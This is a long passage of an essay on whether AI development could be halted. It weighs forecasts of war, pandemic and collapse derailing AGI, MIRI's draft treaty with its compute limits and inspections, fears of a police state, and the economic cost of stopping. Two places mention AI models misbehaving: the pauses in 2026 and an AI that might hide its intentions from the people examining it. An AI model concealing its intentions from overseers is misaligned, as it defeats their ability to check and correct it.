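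An invader who captured TSMC's factories intact probably couldn't use them. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, warned that they depend on constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts and software. Engineers might flee or refuse to work, and either side might sabotage the machines.

Chip designers could turn to Samsung or Intel, and Nvidia has used Samsung before, but they would have to outbid other customers for factory space. They would also need to adapt each design to a different manufacturing process, have new masks made (the stencils that carry a chip's pattern) and work out why so many of the first chips were faulty. Replacing all of TSMC's output would also require new factories, and rival chipmakers buy some of their supplies from Taiwan. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected a delay of years. Some chip industry specialists have suggested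 a decade or more, because Taiwan's engineers would be even harder to replace than its buildings.

The Netherlands is another point of failure because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips. Each machine costs about $200 million and fills 40 freight containers. ASML had made only about 150 by late 2022 and expected to make about 60 in 2023. At that rate, replacing 100 machines lost in a war would take twenty months, even if ASML sold none to anyone else.

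Chips already in data centres would keep working if the factories were lost. If chips last five years and a company normally replaces a fifth of them each year, it would still have 60% of them after two years without deliveries. Researchers could use those to look for more efficient methods. A war over Taiwan would therefore stop the growth in computing power long before it stopped AI research, unless the fighting reached the data centres in the United States.

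Power stations and chip factories also take a long time to build. A gas or coal plant takes about four years and a nuclear plant about ten, so a depression that stopped construction for two years could cause shortages well after the economy had recovered. Investors have to commit huge sums in advance (in 2021 TSMC announced that it would spend $100 billion over three years), so even the fear of a war could make a new factory in Taiwan look like a bad investment.

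One of these events can lead to another. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, expects that a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan would cause a worldwide depression. Governments and companies would then have to replace the lost factories while money was scarce.

China might also gain control of the factories without a war. In a scenario from the Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon*, Chinese military pressure on Taiwan reduces TSMC's market value from $700 billion to $300 billion. Beijing then offers to buy 51% of the company and to protect the island's sea and air traffic once the sale is complete. If TSMC accepted and kept its factories running, American AI companies might lose their supply of chips while Chinese ones gained it. That would change who builds advanced AI but might not delay it much.

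### Is it fair to multiply the numbers?

Multiplying ten probabilities gives a small number unless nearly all of them are close to 100%. Ten steps that each have an 80% chance give only 11%. Critics say people commit the multiple-stage fallacy when they split an event into many stages and forget that success at one makes success at the next more likely, or that some stages can be skipped.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about the danger and illustrate it with a forecast from 2015. Nate Silver suggested that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, because he had to survive six stages with a 50% chance at each. But a candidate who has survived five stages is no longer an outsider, and Trump won. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had allowed for this in their own estimates. Their 46% for chips and power, for example, is the probability in a world where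 AGI is already close and people are building factories far faster than they do today.

The 46% may still be too low. It averages seven equally likely possibilities, from AI that needs fewer than 100,000 wafers, the silicon discs that chips are cut from, to AI that needs more than a billion. But by this stage the forecasters have already assumed that AI is cheap to run, which makes the largest requirements less likely. Dropping the top two possibilities raises the average to 64%, but raises the final answer only from 0.4% to about 0.6%.

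A more damaging objection is that the list includes only bad surprises. Governments might join an all-out race to AGI, an expensive early AGI might make the missing scientific breakthroughs, or rapid economic growth might bring in far more investment. One critic supposed that each of these has a 5% chance of putting AI back on schedule when it would otherwise have missed 2043. The chance of at least one is then 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, and the overall forecast becomes

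0.99 × 14% + 0.01 × 38% ≈ 14%.

That is about 35 times the original forecast. The forecasters conceded that they hadn't given such events a separate probability and said it would be very reasonable to do so. But a 5% chance for each lucky break may be too high. On their numbers, AI usually misses the deadline by a long way, so a lucky break would have to bring it forward by decades, whereas a setback might only need to delay it by a few years. If each lucky break has a 1% chance, the total is still about 3%, or eight times their forecast.

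A war could speed up AI development as well as delay it. The Second World War produced the atomic bomb and some of the first electronic computers because governments had urgent reasons to pay for them. A war between the United States and China might lead both to spend enormous sums on AI, but if the fighting closed Taiwan's chip factories, that money would buy far fewer chips.

Critics also questioned the estimate for war, arguing that if chip production grew as much as the forecast assumes, many of the new factories might be outside Taiwan, and an invasion would do less harm. The forecasters called this a great criticism and admitted that they might have relied too much on where factories were in 2023. So far, their original assumption has held up. Production of AI chips grew enormously over the next two years, but the most advanced factories stayed concentrated in Taiwan.

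Links between wars, pandemics and depressions make little difference to the 40% chance of a derailment. The chance would be 30%, the figure for war alone, if every pandemic and depression that derailed AI coincided with a war that also derailed it, and 45% if no two of them ever coincided. The links matter more for how long a derailment lasts, because a country that is fighting a war, treating the sick and running out of money will take longer to rebuild than a country with only one of these problems.

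### What has changed since 2023

The technical estimates have held up worst, at least for software. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that, in only three months, one of its forecasters moved his median date for AI that can take over an AI company's programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. This makes a 60% chance of having the necessary algorithms by 2043 look low. It is much weaker evidence about whether robots will be cheap or whether AI can learn quickly from the physical world.

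Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used self-driving cars as a warning about those problems. They listed more than twenty predictions made since 1940 that had proved too optimistic, and weren't sure that AI would drive as well and as cheaply as people even by 2043. Waymo has since extended its driverless taxi service to several American cities. The old predictions were still wrong, but self-driving now looks like a problem that can be solved after decades of work.

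Money has also been easier to raise than they expected. They thought a single company might find it "wildly difficult" to raise $100 billion for a speculative attempt at AGI, but Anthropic's stock market debut alone raised more than $80 billion.

Events so far have moved the estimates for regulation and for delay caused by AI slightly in the other direction. The forecasters had imagined that an early AGI might advise people to stop, but the companies that paused in 2026 did so mostly because their models misbehaved. A pause of a few weeks is unlikely to determine whether AI arrives by 2043.

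None of the three disasters had derailed AI by late 2026, and the remaining risk shrinks as the deadline approaches. If the yearly risk is constant, a 40% chance of derailment between 2023 and the deadline leaves about 34% for the sixteen years after 2026. For someone who expects advanced AI within five years, the same yearly risk gives only about a 12% chance that a disaster comes first. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves advised readers who expected transformative AGI within five or ten years to reduce their estimates of derailment substantially.

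### A longer deadline makes disasters matter less

The forecast for 2100 is more relevant to Harris's argument than the one for 2043. A longer period should contain more wars, pandemics and depressions. Yet the chance that at least one of them makes transformative AGI miss the deadline falls from 40% to 16%:

1 − 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 16%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that a disaster could stop AI development for decades and still not prevent transformative AGI by 2100, because people would have time to recover. To prevent it, the disaster would have to leave people permanently unable to build the technology, or no longer interested in it. Asked about transformative AGI by 2053, Sanders guessed 3%, partly because the ten extra years after 2043 would leave more time to recover from rare setbacks.

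Their estimates for 2100 are quick guesses, without the pages of evidence that support their estimates for 2043, but the reasoning is sound. A war that closed Taiwan's chip factories for eight years would be decisive for whether advanced AI is built by 2043, but would matter little to whether it is ever built.

### Would a true collapse end AI or postpone it?

Few of the disasters in the 2023 forecast would amount to a collapse. A group of about 30 superforecasters and experts gave a 2% chance that nuclear war would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Harris means a disaster that would stop progress for good, so much greater losses are worth considering.

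Luisa Rodriguez considered catastrophes that kill 50%, 90% and 99.99% of people in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* (2020). The two worse cases also included damage to infrastructure and a severe change in climate. She thought it unlikely that even the worst would lead directly to extinction. Hundreds of thousands of people would survive, in many separate groups, and they could live on stored food and other supplies while they learned to farm. Some groups would probably die out, but humanity would go extinct only if all of them did.

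After a collapse, survivors would have to rebuild an industrial civilization before they could make microchips and resume work on AI. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill says he thinks they very probably would rebuild one. They would start with crops and animals that earlier farmers spent thousands of years breeding, and they would have libraries and machines they could take apart. One of his examples is Hiroshima, which regained its pre-war population in little more than a decade after the atomic bomb.

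Hiroshima had help from the rest of Japan, though, whereas after a worldwide collapse nobody could send engineers or food. The historical evidence on how easily people industrialize is also mixed. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that survivors would do so again if they had to. The Industrial Revolution started only once, but it spread so quickly that nobody can tell whether another region would have industrialized on its own.

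Recovery could take a long time even if it is nearly certain. Making advanced chips requires thousands of specialized suppliers and many customers, so it probably needs a large population. About three billion people were alive when engineers invented the integrated circuit in the late 1950s. The next table shows how long survivors would take to reach that number from each of Luisa Rodriguez's starting points. A growth rate of 1% a year is close to the world's recent rate, while 0.1% is closer to that of a society of poor farmers.

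| Deaths | Survivors | Years to reach 3 billion at 1% growth | Years at 0.1% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 800 million | about 130 | about 1,300 |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | about 830 | about 8,200 |

These are illustrations, not forecasts. The population needed to make chips might be smaller, because people would already know that chips work, or larger, because they had lost the skills. But the illustrations suggest that a collapse could easily delay AI for longer than any treaty has lasted, and at the slower rate for longer than recorded history.

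Harris's argument depends on a permanent stop, and even a delay of 8,200 years would be temporary. Short of extinction, a collapse would stop AI permanently only if something prevented the survivors from ever regaining today's level of technology.

A lack of fuel might slow recovery from a collapse. Britain industrialized with coal that miners could reach using simple tools, and people have since burned much of the most accessible coal and oil. MacAskill worries that using up the rest would make a second industrial revolution harder. Survivors could make charcoal, dam rivers and salvage metal from ruined cities, but nobody has ever industrialized mainly this way.

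Civilization might also collapse again before reaching AI, as in Vinge's "Wheel of Time". For repeated collapses to prevent AI, each would have to be very likely to happen before AI was built. If each new civilization had an even chance of building AI before it fell, the chance that five in a row would fail to build it is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The cycle could last forever only if recovery got harder each time, perhaps because each civilization used up more of the fuel that the next one needed.

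The survivors might also decide not to build AI. If they blamed it for the catastrophe, they might ban it and teach their children to fear it. But then their decision would have stopped AI, rather than the collapse itself, and people can make that decision without a collapse. Their descendants would also have to keep the ban, perhaps for a thousand years after everyone had forgotten the reason for it.

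## What would a lasting halt require, and would it need a police state?

People could decide to stop AI without a collapse, but they would then have to enforce the decision on everyone who disagreed. A halt of a few years probably wouldn't require the police state that some critics predict, because training the most capable AI takes thousands of expensive chips, which inspectors can find and count. A halt of many decades might require one, because dangerous AI will take fewer chips to train as researchers discover better methods, and governments might one day have to watch ordinary computers.

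### A draft treaty

One of the most detailed plans for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped to found. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a fifteen-article draft treaty to stop everyone from building such AI, possibly for decades.

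They want the United States and China to lead the treaty and nearly every other country to join. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries stopped, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Under the treaty, the rules for training an AI would depend on how much computation the training used:

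| Computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Less than 10²² FLOP | Developers need no permission |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers report the run in advance, use only approved methods, and need written consent from American and Chinese inspectors |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the treaty's limit for a new model. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded the limit. Companies could keep running these models, but nobody could train another above the limit without an exemption, which the treaty's technical staff could grant for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what an AI can do, but they chose to limit computation because it is easy to measure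 and nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

Each country would also have 120 days to register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists own that many. A training run on 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, which makes a small unregistered cluster impractical for banned training. Owners could keep their chips, though some would have to move them into a larger data centre and use them over the internet. Inspectors would check that registered chips were running existing models or doing other permitted work. If inspectors couldn't confirm this, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

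Governments already monitor nuclear sites in similar ways. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency watches nuclear sites around the world with more than 1,400 cameras. Almost all advanced AI chips come from a few factories, so inspectors could track new ones from the production line to the data centre. Finding chips that companies have already sold would be harder. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could locate large data centres within weeks, but they expect smaller clusters to be harder to find.

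An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. This would give both countries a reason to sign, but it would weaken the inspections. A country that suspected another of a secret project could ask for a "challenge inspection", and the suspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could apparently veto an inspection of its own sites. Each would then have to rely on its spies and satellites to check on the other.

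### Countries that refuse

Members would not sell chips or chipmaking machines to a country that stayed outside the treaty. If that country worked on superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Other members would promise not to retaliate for an attack that was necessary and proportionate. Abecassis, who helped write the treaty, describes it as a defensive military coalition.

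A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making more. The remaining members could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence after it left.

These provisions put Yudkowsky's best-known demands into legal language. In a March 2023 article for *Time*, he called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies, and said countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He also wanted to shut down all large clusters of AI chips, whereas MIRI's treaty would let them run existing models. Scher and colleagues also restrict the use of force. An attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and couldn't use the attack to seize territory or overthrow a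 government.

Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An attack on a data centre in China or Russia could start a nuclear war, even with a clause about proportionate force. The plan therefore depends on the nuclear powers joining willingly, or at least not trying to build superintelligence themselves.

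### A narrower ban

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, compares several ways to slow AI down. He works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself. One proposal he considers is from the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who wants people to build "tool AI" instead of AI that combines generality, autonomy and high capability. For example, a program would count as tool AI if it designed drugs better than any chemist but couldn't do anything else or act on its own.

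MIRI's treaty would also encourage specialized programs for drug discovery and medical diagnosis. The two plans differ more over a general system somewhat more capable than today's. Aguirre might accept one that couldn't act independently, but the treaty would forbid training it if that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Carlsmith suspects that Aguirre's plan would sacrifice more than Aguirre hopes. Companies want AI that can take on an unfamiliar project and finish it without constant instructions, which requires both generality and autonomy.

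Aguirre's plan, too, would rely on controlling chips, with features that reveal where a chip is, meter its use or limit its speed. Such features might make inspections less intrusive, because foreign officials could confirm without entering the building that a chip was doing permitted work. Scher and colleagues think good versions could take another two to five years to develop, so their treaty would start with inspectors.

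### How a fixed limit weakens

A limit on computation gets weaker as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level falls by two-thirds each year.

Suppose a model takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about as much as the largest training runs of 2025 probably used. This is 500 times the treaty's limit. If the computation needed falls by a factor of *g* every year, developers could train an equally capable model without exceeding the limit after

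ln(500) ÷ ln(*g*) years.

| Yearly improvement in methods (*g*) | Time until the model fits under the limit |
|---|---|
| 1.5 (research slows down) | 15 years |
| 3 (the estimated recent rate) | 5.7 years |
| 6 (research speeds up) | 3.5 years |

The calculation assumes that the limit stays fixed, that methods improve at a steady rate and work as well in small training runs as in large ones, and that whoever trains the model knows the latest methods. It leaves out better chips, which make computation cheaper without reducing the amount needed, and better ways of using a model after training, which could make even an old model more capable.

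The rate is uncertain. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computation required halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Across that interval, the model would take between 3.7 and 10.5 years to fit under the limit. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

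Governments could lower the limit on training compute as methods improved, as Yudkowsky proposed in 2023. But if methods kept improving threefold a year, the limit would have to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in just over four years. Soon afterwards, governments would have to ban training runs that initially needed no permission. The limit on unregistered chips would also have to fall, from 16 H100s to one in two and a half years. Governments would then be regulating computers that many small businesses and some individuals can afford.

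A halt might slow research, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments and fewer companies willing to pay them. But by late 2026 AI companies were already using models to do some of the research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues had judged that existing models didn't obviously seem capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence much, so they saw little danger in letting people run them. They warned that once models could substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control how people used them as well as how they trained them, which would be more invasive. When they published the agreement again in July 2026, they still thought it would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", but conceded that advances in AI could make it less effective. Their case for leaving existing models in use is weaker than it was in August 2025.

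### Controlling what people study

To keep methods from improving, the treaty would restrict research as well as training. Members would ban work on faster AI chips and work that made general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. They would also ban funding, publishing or teaching anything the treaty's staff had classified as prohibited. Officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organizations.

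This is the most authoritarian part of the plan, and Scher and colleagues say they don't like it either. They argue that it would affect few people, because the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only a few hundred are essential. But around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may have some basic technical knowledge of AI. If better methods let amateurs do dangerous work, a government would have to watch a large part of the public rather than one small profession.

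The United States has long restricted some research without becoming a police state. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. But the courts have never settled whether this violates the right to free speech. Nuclear weapons were also a government secret from the start, whereas AI researchers have published most of their basic methods, which universities teach to undergraduates.

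Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that a determined government could stop most AI research within its own borders. He is much less optimistic that one government could verify that another had stopped. A new data centre is large and uses a lot of electricity, but research on algorithms can be much less conspicuous, as the Soviet Union's secret work on biological weapons was. Carlsmith thinks that being highly confident that nobody anywhere was doing secret AI research would require "extremely scary" surveillance, much worse than controlling chips would require.

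### Would enforcement lead to tyranny?

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil made an early version of the argument that a lasting halt would need a police state. He was answering the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had proposed "relinquishing" the most dangerous research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Kurzweil thought that only a totalitarian government could suppress such broad fields, and that a ban would drive research underground, where the least responsible people would continue it. He did support giving up a few narrow technologies, such as machines that could copy themselves in the wild.

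Kurzweil's point about going underground is strongest for research that needs little equipment and weaker for frontier AI, because a criminal gang can't easily hide a data centre that uses as much electricity as a town. His point about totalitarianism depends on how much a government bans. MIRI's treaty would leave most of science alone and allow most uses of AI, so it is closer to the narrow bans he accepted than to a ban on whole fields. But its restrictions on research would have to expand if researchers found a way to build dangerous AI without many chips.

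Barnett argues in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that pausing AI for more than a few decades would probably require a world government, and plausibly a global police state. Countries that broke the ban could become enormously rich, perhaps richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. He compares them to tax havens, which profit from undercutting everyone else and so persist despite other governments' repeated attempts to get rid of them. If some countries refused to join a world government, the others might have to go to war with them.

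Barnett also expects advanced AI to become very cheap to train. A human brain may do the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or roughly 10²⁴ over the first thirty years of life. If people learned to train a machine as efficiently as a brain learns, they could build human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost around $1 million in 2023. The limit in MIRI's treaty happens to be 10²⁴ FLOP as well. The price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945. Barnett calculates that even if an international ban made chips eleven times as expensive, a decade of ordinary progress could bring their price back down.

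The comparison with tax havens understates how hard governments would try to enforce a halt. They tolerate losing some revenue to a tax haven, but they would do much more to stop another country's AI project if they thought it might kill them. Even on taxes, they have made some progress. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax for large companies, though the United States later obtained an exemption for its own. Barnett's point about cheap training is more serious, because it doesn't depend on how governments behave. If anyone could build advanced AI on a home computer, even an honest and determined government would struggle to stop everyone.

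In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers this kind of danger by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white or grey, meaning helpful or mixed, but one could be black, an invention that by default destroys the civilization that makes it. For example, if anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from ordinary materials, a few people out of billions would probably use one. To prevent that, governments might have to watch everyone all the time. Bostrom imagines a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that everyone must keep on. Computers analyse the recordings, and "freedom officers" step in when someone behaves suspiciously.

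Bostrom was describing what an extreme danger might require, not recommending that anyone build such a system now. His argument supports Barnett's only if dangerous AI becomes about as cheap as the home-made bomb. It is also a problem for people who oppose a halt, because if research keeps making dangerous AI cheaper, governments may eventually be tempted to watch everyone even without a halt. Opponents would need another defence against misused home-made AI, such as better AI for the police and the army.

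Nora Belrose, who wrote *AI pause will likely backfire*, doubts that a global pause would work but fears the consequences if it did. During the 2023 debate she put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30–40% if efforts to stop AI succeeded, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from failing to align AI (make it pursue the goals people intend) at only 1–2%. She therefore considered tyranny the greater danger. Someone who shares her estimate of tyranny but puts the chance of an AI takeover at 50% could easily reach the opposite conclusion.

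Manheim replied that Belrose hadn't said what kind of success she meant, and that a new world body with its own army would be very different from an ordinary treaty with inspections. He pointed out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty had limited the spread of nuclear weapons, imperfectly, without creating a world government. Belrose answered that she had given the ordinary treaty some chance, but thought a successful ban would very probably need global governance.

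Scott Alexander thinks treaties are more likely to fail, because countries don't sign them or because they don't work, than to lead to tyranny. If he is right, a campaign for a halt would usually fail without leading to tyranny. Belrose's figures put the chance of tyranny at 35% if a halt succeeds. If a campaign had a 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that it would lead to tyranny would be about 0.05 × 35%, or less than 2%. But that is only the risk of campaigning, and 35% is still the relevant number for someone who wants a halt to succeed.

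That 35% looks too high for a treaty like MIRI's in its first few years. Inspectors would visit data centres and interview AI researchers, but most people would never meet an inspector. Emergency powers can outlast the emergency, though. Barnett gives the example of East Germany, where politics still differ from the west's decades after reunification. He fears a police state created to stop AI would damage the world's institutions in the same way, even after the halt ended.

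### Power without a halt

Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but they think that racing to superintelligence is more likely to lead to tyranny. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. This is a good reply to optimists, who expect people to be able to control superintelligence. The argument matters less to MIRI, because a superintelligence that nobody can control won't make anybody a dictator.

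Carlsmith is less sure that a halt would reduce the concentration of power. He distinguishes a regulator, which approves or rejects what others build, from an organization that builds AI itself. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft but has no air force. If governments instead merged all frontier research into one project, or let one country enforce the halt with overwhelming military power, the people in charge might become very hard to remove. He also worries that a halt could let authoritarian countries catch up with democratic ones that would otherwise have stayed ahead.

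The amount of force needed would depend partly on how many people wanted to cheat. Like Borretti, Carlsmith thinks that rivals who fear superintelligence might hold back even without a penalty. In his example, the risk of extinction is 10% if neither country rushes to build it and 50% if one does. A leader who believed these numbers might well wait as long as the other country did. Persuading people that AI is dangerous therefore reduces the need for policing, though anyone who remained unconvinced would not have this reason to wait.

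### Who would end the halt?

Suppose that ten years into a halt, a company claims it has learned to build superintelligence safely. A national regulator could review the company's evidence and keep its methods secret from competitors. Carlsmith sees no obvious equivalent for the whole world. American officials would expect any Chinese member of an international review panel to pass the methods to Beijing, and Chinese officials would have the same fear about American members. Leaked methods would also help anyone with a secret project. The two countries could share everything, but the one ahead would lose its lead.

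It would be simpler to forbid further progress and decide later how to resume, but Barnett thinks a halt with no clear way out would tend to last. He expects that if governments demanded proof that a new AI was safe, developers couldn't provide it for decades, perhaps centuries, because an AI might hide its intentions even from people who examined it closely. Governments might also fear that lifting the halt would cause a sudden jump in AI's abilities, since developers could then use all the chips and methods that had accumulated during the halt.

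Scher and colleagues don't require proof before lifting the restrictions. Their conditions might include several years of success at solving alignment problems, broad agreement among experts that the methods work, and a single internationally monitored project to build the AI. But the treaty has no end date, and the United States and China could each veto a change to its limits. They intended the veto to stop countries from weakening the rules under pressure, but it would also let either government keep the halt going after everyone else thought it was safe to stop.

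### Five years, fifteen years or fifty

A halt of about five years could rely mainly on controlling chips. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing anyone from building world-ending AI for at least a few years, and possibly somewhat longer. He expects those first years to be the most valuable for safety research. Such a halt would need foreign inspectors in data centres but not a world government. Barnett's argument that a pause would require a police state concerns pauses of more than a few decades. Even a short halt would carry a risk of war, because a country could bomb a data centre in the first month.

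A fifteen-year halt with the same fixed limit would require research to slow to a little over a third of the recent rate, as in the table's slowest case (a factor of 1.5 a year instead of 3). Governments would probably have to restrict publication and keep track of thousands of researchers. Those researchers would lose significant freedom, as nuclear weapons scientists do under secrecy rules, but the public could remain as free as before. The halt would be most vulnerable to a secret government programme in another country, and spying on ordinary citizens would be a poor way to find one.

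For the limit to last fifty years, methods could improve by no more than about 13% a year, since 1.13⁵⁰ is about 450. Faster progress would force governments to keep lowering the limit until they were regulating ordinary computers, and Barnett's and Bostrom's fears would then be realistic. Advanced AI may require some minimum amount of computation, which would make a long halt easier to enforce, but nobody knows how much.

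How long a halt should last depends partly on what people want to do with the time. Carlsmith hopes that AI itself will do much of the safety research, so a few years might make a large difference. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares would rather use the time to make people more intelligent, because they doubt that today's researchers are clever enough to make superintelligence safe. Carlsmith expects most ways of doing this to take more than a decade, since scientists would first have to work out the biology and the enhanced people would then have to do the research. The people most pessimistic about AI therefore tend to need the longest halt, which would also be the hardest to enforce without a police state.

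## Would halting AI wreck the economy?

Even if a halt required no police state, many people could lose their jobs and savings. Technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, their shares make up much of the stock market, and lenders have financed buildings that don't exist yet. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates that a sudden end to this boom would reduce US output by 1.8% by 2028. A badly managed halt could do more damage, but the damage would have to be many times greater to match the Great Depression.

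A halt would have three main economic costs. Companies would stop building many of their data centres, shareholders in AI companies would lose money, and the economy would miss out on any growth that advanced AI would have brought. Only the first two could hit within months. If advanced AI would have added one percentage point a year to growth, output after twenty years would be about 18% lower than it would otherwise have been, but missing out on that growth wouldn't cause banks to fail.

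The fall in share prices and the lost growth also overlap, so adding them together would count some of the same loss twice. Investors buy shares because they expect future profits, and if a halt cancels those profits, the price falls straight away.

### How much building could stop

Alphabet (Google's owner), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest about $750 billion in 2026, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) gives nearly the same total, with about $220 billion from Amazon, $200 billion from Alphabet, $175 billion from Microsoft and $150 billion from Meta. The planned investment equals about 2.4% of American gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year, which is about $31 trillion.

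Much of that money goes abroad. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026) reports that computer equipment makes up roughly three-quarters of the cost of an AI data centre, and that companies such as Nvidia manufacture much of this equipment in Asia. The four companies also build in other countries. Their accounts don't show exactly how much they spend on imports, but a few assumptions give a plausible range.

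| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the $750 billion spent outside the United States | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Share of the American sites' equipment that is imported | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| American output that depends on the spending | $150 billion | $240 billion | $420 billion |
| As a share of GDP | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.4% |

Other companies are building too. Gerke (2026) reports in *Amerikas KI-Goldrausch verliert an Schwung* that, by Columbia Business School's calculation, all AI infrastructure spending could reach about 3.6% of American GDP, a larger share than the railways took in the nineteenth century. On the table's middle assumptions, subtracting imports and spending on foreign sites would leave a little over 1% of GDP.

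So if all this building stopped overnight and nothing replaced it, American output would fall by about 1%, and then by somewhat more as laid-off builders cut their own spending. Halting AI development wouldn't stop all the building, because companies would still need data centres to run their existing models. But if the boom continues, a halt would cost more in 2027 than in 2026. LaC News24 cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre owners could spend $1,163 billion in 2027.

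### Why estimates for 2025 run from 92% to nothing

People who fear a halt often cite how much of America's growth comes from AI. The Spokesman-Review mentions one estimate that AI spending produced 92% of the growth in 2025 and another that it produced 39%, while economists at Goldman Sachs think it made "basically zero" difference.

Estimates of AI's contribution to GDP differ mainly in how they treat imports. GDP is consumption plus investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. When a company buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $1 million, so GDP doesn't change. An economist who looks only at investment will credit AI with adding $1 million to GDP.

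The newspaper Kommersant made the opposite mistake when it concluded that AI investment was holding back American growth. Analysts at the Russian firm Euler had told the newspaper that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off growth in the third quarter of 2026, but the same equipment also counts as investment, which cancels the subtraction.

Economists also disagree about what to count as AI. 余, in *AI拉動效應放緩 第3季對美國GDP貢獻度創今年最低*, cites a Barron's calculation that AI-related items produced 37% of growth in the first nine months of 2025. The largest item was software, at 16% of growth, and much of that software would exist without AI. Estimates that account for imports but still credit AI with some growth tend to be modest. Morningstar's *US Economic Outlook* (2026) puts AI's contribution to growth in 2025 at 0.4%, presumably meaning percentage points. Kommersant reports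 that Oxford Economics, in an early 2026 forecast, expected the same boost from AI investment.

These small numbers can make a halt look less harmful than it would be, because growth depends on the change in spending, while a halt would affect all of it. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports that the four companies invested $207 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier. Only the $94 billion increase could add to growth over that year, but if the companies had stopped investing, the whole $207 billion would have disappeared. If they instead kept spending $207 billion every quarter, their investment would add nothing more to growth, but nobody would lose a job.

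Because the United States imports AI hardware, other countries would bear part of the cost of a halt. The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026) reports that the IMF recently raised its growth forecasts for countries that supply this hardware, including South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand. Those countries would lose orders for equipment that, as an import, adds nothing to American GDP.

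### Would the workers and money sit idle?

Matthew Yglesias, who writes the newsletter Slow Boring, thinks people exaggerate how much the economy depends on AI. A reader asked him whether an AI slowdown would burst the bubble and crash the economy, so that politicians would have to keep racing. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) objects to "partial equilibrium thinking", which means changing one thing and assuming everything else stays the same. He argues that the resources now dedicated to AI "would not otherwise sit idle", so people who simply subtract data-centre construction from GDP growth overstate how much lower growth would be without it.

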